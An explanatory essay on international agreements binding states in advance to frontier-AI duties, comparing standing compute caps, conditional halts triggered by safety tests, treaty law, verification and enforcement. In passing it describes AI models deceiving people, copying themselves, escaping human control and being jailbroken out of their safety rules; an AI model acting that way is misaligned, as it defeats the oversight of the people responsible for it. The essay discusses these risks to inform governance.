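# International agreements that bind states in advance to duties on frontier AI

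## What it means for a state to commit in advance on frontier AI

In international agreements on frontier AI, governments accept obligations about the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Diplomats and researchers discuss obligations such as limiting or sharing the computing power behind these systems, testing models for danger, and warning and helping other states after an incident. A state commits in advance when it accepts such an obligation now and has to carry it out later, when it may no longer want to. As of early December 2026, no known treaty binds the United States and China, the two states furthest ahead in the field, to any of these obligations.

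In a hypothetical case, two states, Northland and Southland, agree in 2027 that each will halt any large training run (the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a model) if tests show that the model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Both governments intend to comply. In 2030, a test in Northland shows that a model can do this. By then Northland has held an election, its leading company is six months ahead of any in Southland, and the new government wants the run to continue.

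These two states accepted a conditional duty, an obligation that begins only when an agreed event, the trigger, occurs. Signing was easy because neither side gave anything up in 2027. Three years later, one party bears the whole burden, at the moment when it has the most to lose. The two states will probably quarrel first over the trigger, including whether the test was sound, who ran it, and whether a positive result on one version of the model counts against the next.

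They could instead have chosen a standing duty, which applies continuously from the day the agreement takes effect. For example, they could have agreed that no developer in either country may train above a fixed size. The 2030 test would then be irrelevant, and Northland's new government would have to undo a limit that its companies had already been subject to for three years. The drawback is that a standing duty restricts both states from the first day, before anyone has shown them a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues proposed a limit of this kind in 2025, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, builds on their proposal to examine when and how such a limit should loosen.

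Or the two states could have promised to accept rules that somebody else would write later. Northland's new government would then face a rule that had not been written when its predecessor made the promise. Finke recommends something similar for ending a limit on development. The limit would hold for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start of that period, would work out the conditions under which development could safely go further. Those conditions could take account of what is learned in the meantime, but a state would have to trust an organisation that does not exist when it commits.

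Actual proposals combine these promises. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers of models above a certain size must undergo routine audits (a standing duty) and must pause if the auditors judge the risk unacceptable (a conditional duty).

### The life of a treaty

Treaty law determines whether any of this binds Northland. States wrote down most of that law in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of the content as customary law. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title (pact, protocol, accord).

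A state usually signs a treaty first, but for most important treaties its signature does not yet bind it to the main duties. That takes ratification, the formal act by which a state tells the others that it consents to be bound, typically after a vote at home. Between signing and ratifying, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. So if a hypothetical state, Northland, signed in 2027 and its parliament never voted on ratification, a new government could announce that it does not intend to ratify and continue training frontier models without breaching the treaty or Article 18.

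A treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. Negotiators can set any date or condition for this. If they set none, the treaty enters into force only once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound, so one slow parliament can delay it for all of them. States that want to start sooner can apply the treaty provisionally, but unless they agree otherwise, any of them can stop by notifying the others that it will not become a party.

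A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty to exclude or change a provision's effect on itself. In a treaty with many parties, Northland might accept the halt on training "except for models developed by its armed forces". In a treaty between two states, such a statement amounts to reopening the negotiation. The parties can forbid reservations. If they do not, a reservation still may not contradict the treaty's object and purpose, and in most cases a state that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted it.

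The parties can later amend a treaty by agreement. It can be terminated on its own terms, by the consent of all the parties, or on a few legal grounds, such as a serious breach by another party. Whether one state can leave early on its own depends mostly on the withdrawal clause, which sets the terms of exit.

Under Article 26, the treaty is binding on the parties while it is in force and "must be performed by them in good faith". Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). The party is the state, not the government that signed, so Northland's election does not change its legal obligations. Article 27 also bars Northland from citing a domestic statute as an excuse for not performing the treaty.

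However, no one is charged with enforcing the rule. If Northland keeps training anyway, Southland's remedy under Article 60 is to suspend or terminate the treaty, which frees Southland to train as well. This is a poor remedy because the agreement was meant to keep both states from training. Finke assumes that the signatories have no technical means to switch off each other's training runs, and concludes that states would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations.

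Even Article 26 does not apply to a political declaration, in which governments state an intention, often at a summit, without meaning to create legal duties. In November 2024, as the Los Angeles Times reported, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Two years later President Trump and President Xi reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and the public knows of it because the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television. (SI, for "superintelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI.) Such understandings can still matter, because a leader who has made one in public faces some consequences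 for going back on it. But Northland's new government could drop one at any time without giving notice.

A legally binding treaty can still require little of the states that join it. The Council of Europe's 2024 agreement on AI is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the efforts that many researchers find insufficient, because many of those efforts consist of voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles.

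### What the promises are about: compute and tests

Most proposals start from training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, some 24 times as much, and describes that as the largest known training run.

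Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what thirty wind turbines produce in a year, and cost $490 million. It warns that these figures rely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. The GPT-4 estimate is better supported because it is based on the hardware and the length of the training run, but Epoch AI still marks it as low-precision. Both estimates are good enough to compare with regulatory thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which both models exceed. Most proposals for international agreements set a lower threshold, in one case 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

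An AI security institute, called a "safety institute" in some countries, is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU have each set up one or something like it. Testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks, deceiving people, helping someone acquire a weapon, or making copies of the model that spread on their own. In the invented case, an institute's report would be the trigger. Present methods may not be reliable enough for that, since the UK institute has stated that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which the institutes would have authority to pause development as well as test models.

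### Four ways for one state to say no

Northland can get out of its promise without openly defying it. Here, "veto" means any power a single state has to block a joint decision, refuse a new rule, leave the agreement or decline to carry it out at home.

States blocked a deal in Geneva in November 2026. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified, met to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can stop a deal. Nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), and arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia spoke against them. The parties agreed to talk for two more years. If Northland and Southland had left confirmation of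 the positive test to a joint committee that worked by consensus, Northland's delegate alone could block it.

A state can quietly refuse a new rule, and the law of treaties allows this by default. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it. Suppose Northland, Southland and ten other states agree to lower their treaty's compute limit because better algorithms can now produce the same model with less compute. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, Northland can still decline to join the amendment, keep the old limit and remain a member in good standing. This default matters most for promises to accept later rules, so the drafters of such promises have to override it in the text.

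North Korea is an example of a state leaving a treaty. In 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which allows a party to withdraw if it explains the extraordinary events that led it to do so. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but North Korea has tested nuclear weapons anyway.

A state can exercise the last veto without announcing it, by staying in the treaty, disputing nothing, and not doing at home what the treaty requires. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican nationals whom the police had not told of their treaty right to consular help. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court agreed that the obligation existed in international law but held that it did not bind the Texas courts, because Congress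 had passed no law to give it effect. Texas executed José Medellín that August. Similarly, Northland could ratify the halt while its parliament never gives any agency the power to order a company to stop.

### Treaty time and AI time

Two determined governments can bring an arms control treaty into force fairly quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the talks that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in November 1969, and the treaty entered into force in October 1972, just under three years later. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty took more than twelve years, from June 1982 to December 1994. The Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, ceased to exist between signature and entry into force, so the Northland case is not far-fetched.

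Talks among many states can run longer without producing a treaty. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that the discussions on autonomous weapons are in their 14th year. The new target for a possible accord is 2028.

Frontier AI changes while states negotiate over it. In 2026 the leading companies released new frontier models every few months. The compute used to train frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that pace held, the largest training runs would grow about a hundredfold in the time the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took. (Over the twelve years of the strategic arms treaty, they would grow by a factor in the hundreds of millions, which should not be taken as a forecast.) A fixed compute threshold in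 a treaty would therefore go out of date quickly. The first model that Epoch AI believes passed 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

If ratification takes years and a dangerous model can arrive within months, a state that waits for the danger before negotiating will be too late. But an agreement that diplomats finish early describes AI as it was that year. Finke also cites an estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Chinese models could overtake American ones while delegations are still arguing about definitions.

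There are three main positions on this problem. Some want binding limits at once. Scher and colleagues propose a cap on training compute, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 with a very low threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Others want states to agree now on duties that take effect later, as Scholefield and colleagues do with their power to pause if audits turn out badly. The Trump administration holds that such decisions should stay national. VOA reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 the president opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His Treasury Secretary, however, was preparing to exchange testing practices with Beijing and set up a channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China is harder to classify. Jake Sullivan, national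 security adviser to President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap.

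## The case for binding limits from the first day

Nobody can predict from the size of a training run what the resulting model will be able to do. Developers find out by testing it afterwards. Supporters of immediate binding limits base their case on this uncertainty. If a future run produces a system that escapes human control, testing will come too late, and earlier runs may have given no clear warning.

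In the Northland case, the duty to halt began with a positive test, which requires a finished model. By the time an institute reports the result, the model exists as a file that someone can steal, leak or publish. A standing limit on training compute would have stopped the run before that file existed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a full draft agreement. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The agreement would stop everyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. The team thinks this could take decades, mainly because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems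 to pursue the goals people intend.

### Why not pause later?

Before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training, which takes thousands of specialised chips and is hard to hide. Once one exists, they also have to control inference (running the finished model), which Scher and colleagues expect to require far more invasive monitoring. A model that can do AI research could also find ways to train its successors with fewer chips, which would make limits on hardware less effective. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of this, but newer models have been released since. If that judgement no longer holds, their draft agreement is already too weak, because it lets people keep running the models they have.

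Delay also makes the limits harder to check. Chips spread to more owners, and governments that understand the stakes may start building secret data centres. Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third the size of the previous year's to detect the same capability. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

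Another argument for binding limits is the scale of the possible harm. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if developers build AI that outperforms humans at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times smaller. These survey figures are opinions rather than measurements, and the other 62% put the chance below 10%. But the argument can hold even if the chance is much lower, provided that the harm would be irreversible and that nobody could identify the point of danger beforehand. The second condition is fairly easy to defend.

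Aaron Scher said in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a plan in which American companies race to beat China leaves only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

The case for an early limit does not establish where that limit should be. If nobody knows which training run would be dangerous, nobody knows that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is safe or that one of 10²⁶ is not. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute and Grok 4 about five hundred times as much, and neither model escaped human control. Scher and colleagues defend the low cap as a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in a little over four years. The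 cap alone would therefore provide a few years' delay, and a delay of decades would also require restrictions on research.

### What the agreement would prohibit

The draft requires each state to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Developers need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They don't need permission for runs below 10²² FLOP and don't have to report them.

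For a run in the middle band, the state first sends the coalition's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then go to the site, and both must approve in writing before training starts. They check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody has been doing forbidden research. During the run the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. (This is a conditional duty, so even the most prominent proposal for immediate limits contains a few promises about later events.)

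The draft has a separate rule for existing models. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. No government can recall published weights, so the draft lets people keep using existing models but bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. This limit is meant to allow small adjustments and prevent large improvements.

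Under Article II, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to create superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. A company that, without first getting an exemption, trained a large model to translate legal documents would be in the same legal position as one that set out to build a superintelligence. Exemptions are available for things like medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and they can cover training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

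To make the limits checkable, each state has 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of AI chips on its territory with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, and move it into a declared, monitored site. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Large data centres can stay where they are, and owners keep their chips and may keep running permitted models on them. States must update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

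The choice of sixteen follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Sixteen of them, at half their theoretical speed, manage

16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

At that rate, someone cheating with one unregistered cluster could reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴. Twenty unregistered clusters working together could in principle reach 10²⁴ in about five weeks, so the draft also restricts research into training one model across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

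New chips come under watch from the factory onwards. Where monitoring isn't possible, production stops.

The limits on research will probably be the most controversial part. Article VIII restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. A research division sorts this work into "controlled" (allowed under supervision) and "prohibited". States may not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

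Under the draft, each state creates or empowers an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials can interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps some hundreds are critical to frontier work. But the draft doesn't draw a usable line between general improvements and applications. For example, a better way to train a model to read medical scans might also work for training models in general. The draft leaves such cases to the research division, so a state that signs does not know exactly what it has agreed to forbid.

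The agreement's Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, either of which can block its decisions. Beneath it, the Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists and coordinates inspections. If waiting would pose a security risk, its director-general can immediately make thirty-day changes to the compute thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research.

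Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would deprive the world of useful AI and the United States of its technological lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. They also accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

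They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign. So they sketch a staged route, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such. It begins with a joint declaration and a promise not to be first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Annual confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs follow, and the limits themselves come only in the fourth stage. "From the first day" therefore means the first day of the final agreement, which could be years away. MIRI has held a similar position for some time. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours first building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI, and calling a coordinated halt later.

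### Two earlier drafts

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty sets its threshold at a thousandth of the Strict Threshold. By the calculation above, sixteen H100s would reach the draft's threshold in under a day. The draft would also have states prepare emergency response plans. The 2025 agreement has no article on emergencies, although Scher and colleagues list incident response among the steps governments could start on domestically.

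The more direct predecessor is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online as a companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is blunter about timing. In a footnote, it acknowledges that some states might prefer smaller steps that only keep a shutdown possible, but advises against this because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

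The two texts share their training thresholds, the sixteen-chip line, the 120-day deadline and most of their wording. They differ mainly in who does the work and how much research they restrict.

| Subject | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body (Art. III) | A new agency with a 15-seat council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | A council of the United States and China, which can add members |
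| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP (Art. IV) | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, but it can extend the deadline | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Details of declared runs (Art. IV) | The agency keeps them confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares them with the United States and China |
| Moving chips (Art. V) | The agency must have a chance to observe | The technical body must approve |
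| Chip production (Art. VI) | Monitoring, with no ceiling on output | Monitoring, and the council may cap yearly output |
| Restricted research (Art. VIII) | Any gain in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Watching researchers (Art. IX) | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
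| Inspections at short notice (Art. X) | The agency's own officials | A team that both the inspected and the requesting state approve |

The United States and China would probably find the later version easier to accept, because each would rely on its own inspectors and spies instead of having to trust a new agency. The narrower research ban should also meet less resistance from scientists. But the change leaves other countries worse off. India or Brazil, which could win a seat on the council under the earlier draft, would now accept limits that the United States and China can adjust without them, and would join mainly to keep their access to chips.

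### Is there a way back to development?

One objection is that states would have no way to end a halt safely. If the draft bans more capable models and much of the research behind them, the world could reach 2045 knowing little more about how to build superintelligence safely than it does now.

The main rival proposal, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), tries to avoid this. It is a detailed scenario of a plan called "Plan A", which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the underlying view as a belief that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Two of *AI 2040*'s six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, had earlier given feedback on the agreement by Scher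 and colleagues.

According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A rests on four principles. First, states forbid rapid, automated leaps in AI research, so that progress stays closer to its historical pace. Second, frontier training centres publish their research, including their training methods. Third, several companies in several countries reach comparable levels, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. Fourth, the parties can undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapses, for example with kill switches that each side holds over its rival's computing power.

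Supporters of Plan A argue that capable models are useful for safety research, both as things to study and as assistants, and that a halt would waste that help. They also doubt that any such agreement would last for decades, and want to learn as much as possible before it fails.

Defenders of the halt can point out that the draft includes a way out of it, though it leaves the exact conditions open. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, and lets the technical body change the thresholds. The last two of its six stages are solving the problems that stand in the way of superintelligence and then building it. If the coalition did start approving larger runs, the result would look a lot like Plan A.

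This leaves only the default in dispute. Under Plan A, models keep improving slowly unless someone finds a reason to stop, while under the halt they stay where they are unless someone persuades two governments to allow more. The choice depends largely on whether people can get trustworthy safety research out of models that are stronger than today's but short of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt it, arguing that early systems might be too weak to solve alignment and that systems strong enough to solve it might be too dangerous to use. They call relying on this plan an irresponsible gamble. It's hard to see what evidence could settle this in advance, since nobody has built the models in question.

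Plan A has its own risk of collapse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines the threat to destroy computing power if one side defects. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. China can carry out the threat, and both countries lose all their data centres, or it can race, and both keep them. Destroying the data centres would immediately do great harm to Chinese citizens and companies. It also wouldn't help China win, because the United States, already ahead, could copy its models and algorithms to safety beforehand. If China would rather race, the threat isn't credible and won't deter the United States from defecting.

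A halt is less exposed to this, since the parties don't spend years building more powerful models before someone defects. But Scher and colleagues would let existing chips survive and factories make more, and they acknowledge that a state that broke out could move quickly. If the parties dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rejected this option because it would sacrifice the safe uses of AI and because they are optimistic about verification. Someone less optimistic about verification should probably prefer dismantling.

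### States that stay outside

The other objection is that a halt binds only those who join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In a post on this problem, MIRI's governance team lists further ways outsiders could undermine the coalition. Researchers could move abroad, and because frontier research depends on so few people, a handful of departures could make a large difference. A member could secretly place its own research in a country without inspectors. Companies outside could undercut those inside, which would then press their governments to leave. Members would also have to monitor every holdout, which is expensive, especially in the early years, when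 there are many holdouts and few members to share the cost.

MIRI's main answer is to deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Nvidia and other American companies design most of these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the processors, the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Under the draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could keep buying chips and running approved models, and poorer countries would get help with the costs.

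This is a serious answer to the problem of catching up, at least for a country that starts with few chips. It depends heavily on China joining, because China is slowly building its own supply chain and, if left out, is the one country that might eventually make chips without other countries' factories. Taiwan is also a complication, since China claims it and it could hardly sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

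Controls on chips do much less to restrain researchers. The draft forbids members and their citizens to assist prohibited research anywhere, and MIRI adds that researchers who move abroad to continue it should know they risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, so a rogue state would have to pay more to recruit them. But a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such efforts are the hardest to detect.

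If all this fails, Article XII of the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against both members and non-members. Except in emergencies, these start with sanctions and visa bans, and they can escalate to sabotage, the seizure of chips or air strikes on data centres. Members promise not to treat such actions as aggression.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the draft would not bind states that stay outside it. To justify using force against them, the draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article preserves the right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. If the coalition bombed a country's data centre, that country would probably consider it an act of war, and if it had nuclear weapons it might use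 them. Scher and colleagues state the threat openly anyway because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with such countries. North Korea is an awkward choice because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the severe sanctions that followed its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to stop its nuclear programme. MIRI's stated goal is at least the level of adherence that the treaty enjoys. The treaty has 191 parties, more than almost any other, but four countries that never joined or later withdrew have the bomb. Many people would count that as a success for a nuclear treaty, but by MIRI's own reasoning, a superintelligence in any one of those four countries would defeat an agreement on AI.

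## The case for agreeing now on duties that begin later

A government that doubts the danger of frontier AI has little reason to accept a halt that begins when it signs. It might accept one that begins only if somebody demonstrates the danger. Supporters of conditional agreements hope to win over such governments and to have inspectors and legal powers in place before anyone needs them.

Suppose a treaty requires a country to halt large training runs only if a model reaches an agreed trigger, and that the halt would cost the country $200 billion. One minister sees a 5% chance that any model will ever reach the trigger, so she puts the expected cost of joining at about $10 billion. A colleague puts the chance at 60%, for an expected cost of $120 billion, but he also thinks the country will probably need the protection. Both can vote for the treaty, whereas an immediate halt would require them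 to accept the full $200 billion.

However, the first minister agreed because she didn't expect to pay. If a test sets off the trigger, the cost to her government rises from $10 billion to $200 billion. Signing a conditional agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a state will comply than signing a standing limit, which costs something from the first day.

States can also postpone the burden by agreeing now on aims and a forum, and writing the duties once they know more. Diplomats dealt with the ozone layer this way in the 1980s, and several proposals for AI take the same approach.

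### From company promises to a treaty

The idea of a trigger entered AI policy mainly through promises by companies. In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and 22 other researchers published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They asked AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, promising to take specific safety measures if their models turn out to have specific dangerous abilities. These commitments were meant to fill the gap until governments finished writing regulations. The researchers also said governments should be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable models.

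Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his main example, the trigger is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting this advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even keep it, and would probably have to pause development when it saw that a model was close to having this ability.

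Both conditions were hard to meet in 2024. Users could "jailbreak" models, or talk them out of their safety rules, and anyone with a model's weights could undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. A developer that published the weights of such a model would therefore break the commitment.

This promise is milder than the one Northland made. Northland agreed to stop training after a positive test, whereas a developer in Karnofsky's example may continue if it has good enough safeguards. A treaty could copy the milder version. Northland's new government could then keep its promise without giving up its lead, so it would be more likely to do so. But the two states would also have to agree on which safeguards are good enough, and they could disagree about that as well.

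According to Karnofsky, people who expect the danger soon and people who think it will never come can both accept such a commitment, since the second group expects it to require little more than testing. He also recommends a buffer, so that developers act when test results suggest a model is getting close to the trigger instead of waiting until it has clearly reached it. This is possible because the tests developers run are usually easier than the real task.

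By 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a policy of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would. The policies were uneven. Google DeepMind's listed capability levels and possible safeguards but let the company decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient.

In late 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed moving the commitment from companies to states. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the United States, China and other signatories would agree to halt potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI security institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control.

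### What the conditional treaty would require

Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Observatory, worked out the provisions in 2025. Oversight begins at a threshold of training compute, but they don't give a number. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count compute, such as whether to include compute used to improve a model after its initial training. They could also add other measures of risk.

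There are good reasons for leaving the number open. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, much faster than parliaments can ratify amendments. But leaving the number open makes the promise harder to assess. Other proposals for international agreements set their lowest threshold at levels from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so a state that signs without a number could end up regulating a few companies or a large part of its AI industry.

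A developer that crosses the threshold may continue, which is the main difference from the 10²⁴ FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose. But it must undergo three kinds of audit.

The first covers the model itself. At intervals during development that the institutes approve, testers from an institute or another public body look for dangerous abilities and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They get more access than an ordinary user, at most enough to inspect the model's weights and internal calculations and to train it further to see what it might become able to do. The institutes may also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk stays below a set level. The US nuclear regulator has a comparable target for new reactors, a chance of core damage of less than 1 in 10,000 per year, but there is no accepted method for calculating such a figure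 for an AI model.

A security audit checks whether outsiders could steal the weights, the code or the training data. These audits matter more under a conditional treaty than under a cap, because the treaty allows companies to build powerful models, and a thief could strip out the models' safeguards.

The governance audit covers how the company manages risk, whether it has emergency procedures, and whether its staff take safety seriously. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already do something similar when they read documents and interview employees at nuclear sites. Accredited private firms could carry out the security and governance audits, since these need less access to secrets.

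If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the states must make sure its development stops. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several earlier proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory. One of those proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

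Much of this treaty would apply long before any trigger. States would have to make cloud companies identify their customers and report how much compute they use. They would also have to track sales of AI chips, look for undeclared data centres and accept inspections. The treaty needs these standing duties because no one can report that a model has crossed a line unless somebody was already watching. The sceptical minister would therefore pay for monitoring even if the trigger is never reached, though it would cost far less than a halt.

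### Who decides that the trigger has occurred?

A state with a leading model will have a strong reason to dispute a test result that would stop it. Present tests are open to dispute, and under the conditional treaty states could also disagree about whose test counts. Scholefield and colleagues report that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, because those tests require security clearance and deep access. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results. In the 2030 case, Northland's own institute would have to deliver the finding that halts Northland's leading company, while its government wants the run to continue. Southland would have to rely on the institute's report because it could not examine the model itself.

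The United States and China would face an additional difficulty because, as Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025, China had no official institute, only five organisations that together did similar work. The researchers' proposal has no rule for cases where the institutes disagree.

The wording also leaves unclear what happens when test results are ambiguous. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, states must stop development if the institutes determine that it does. If the tests on Northland's model are ambiguous, the institutes may not be convinced that it is safe, but they may not determine that it is dangerous either. The model would then seem to fail under the first sentence, but the second would not oblige Northland to stop developing it.

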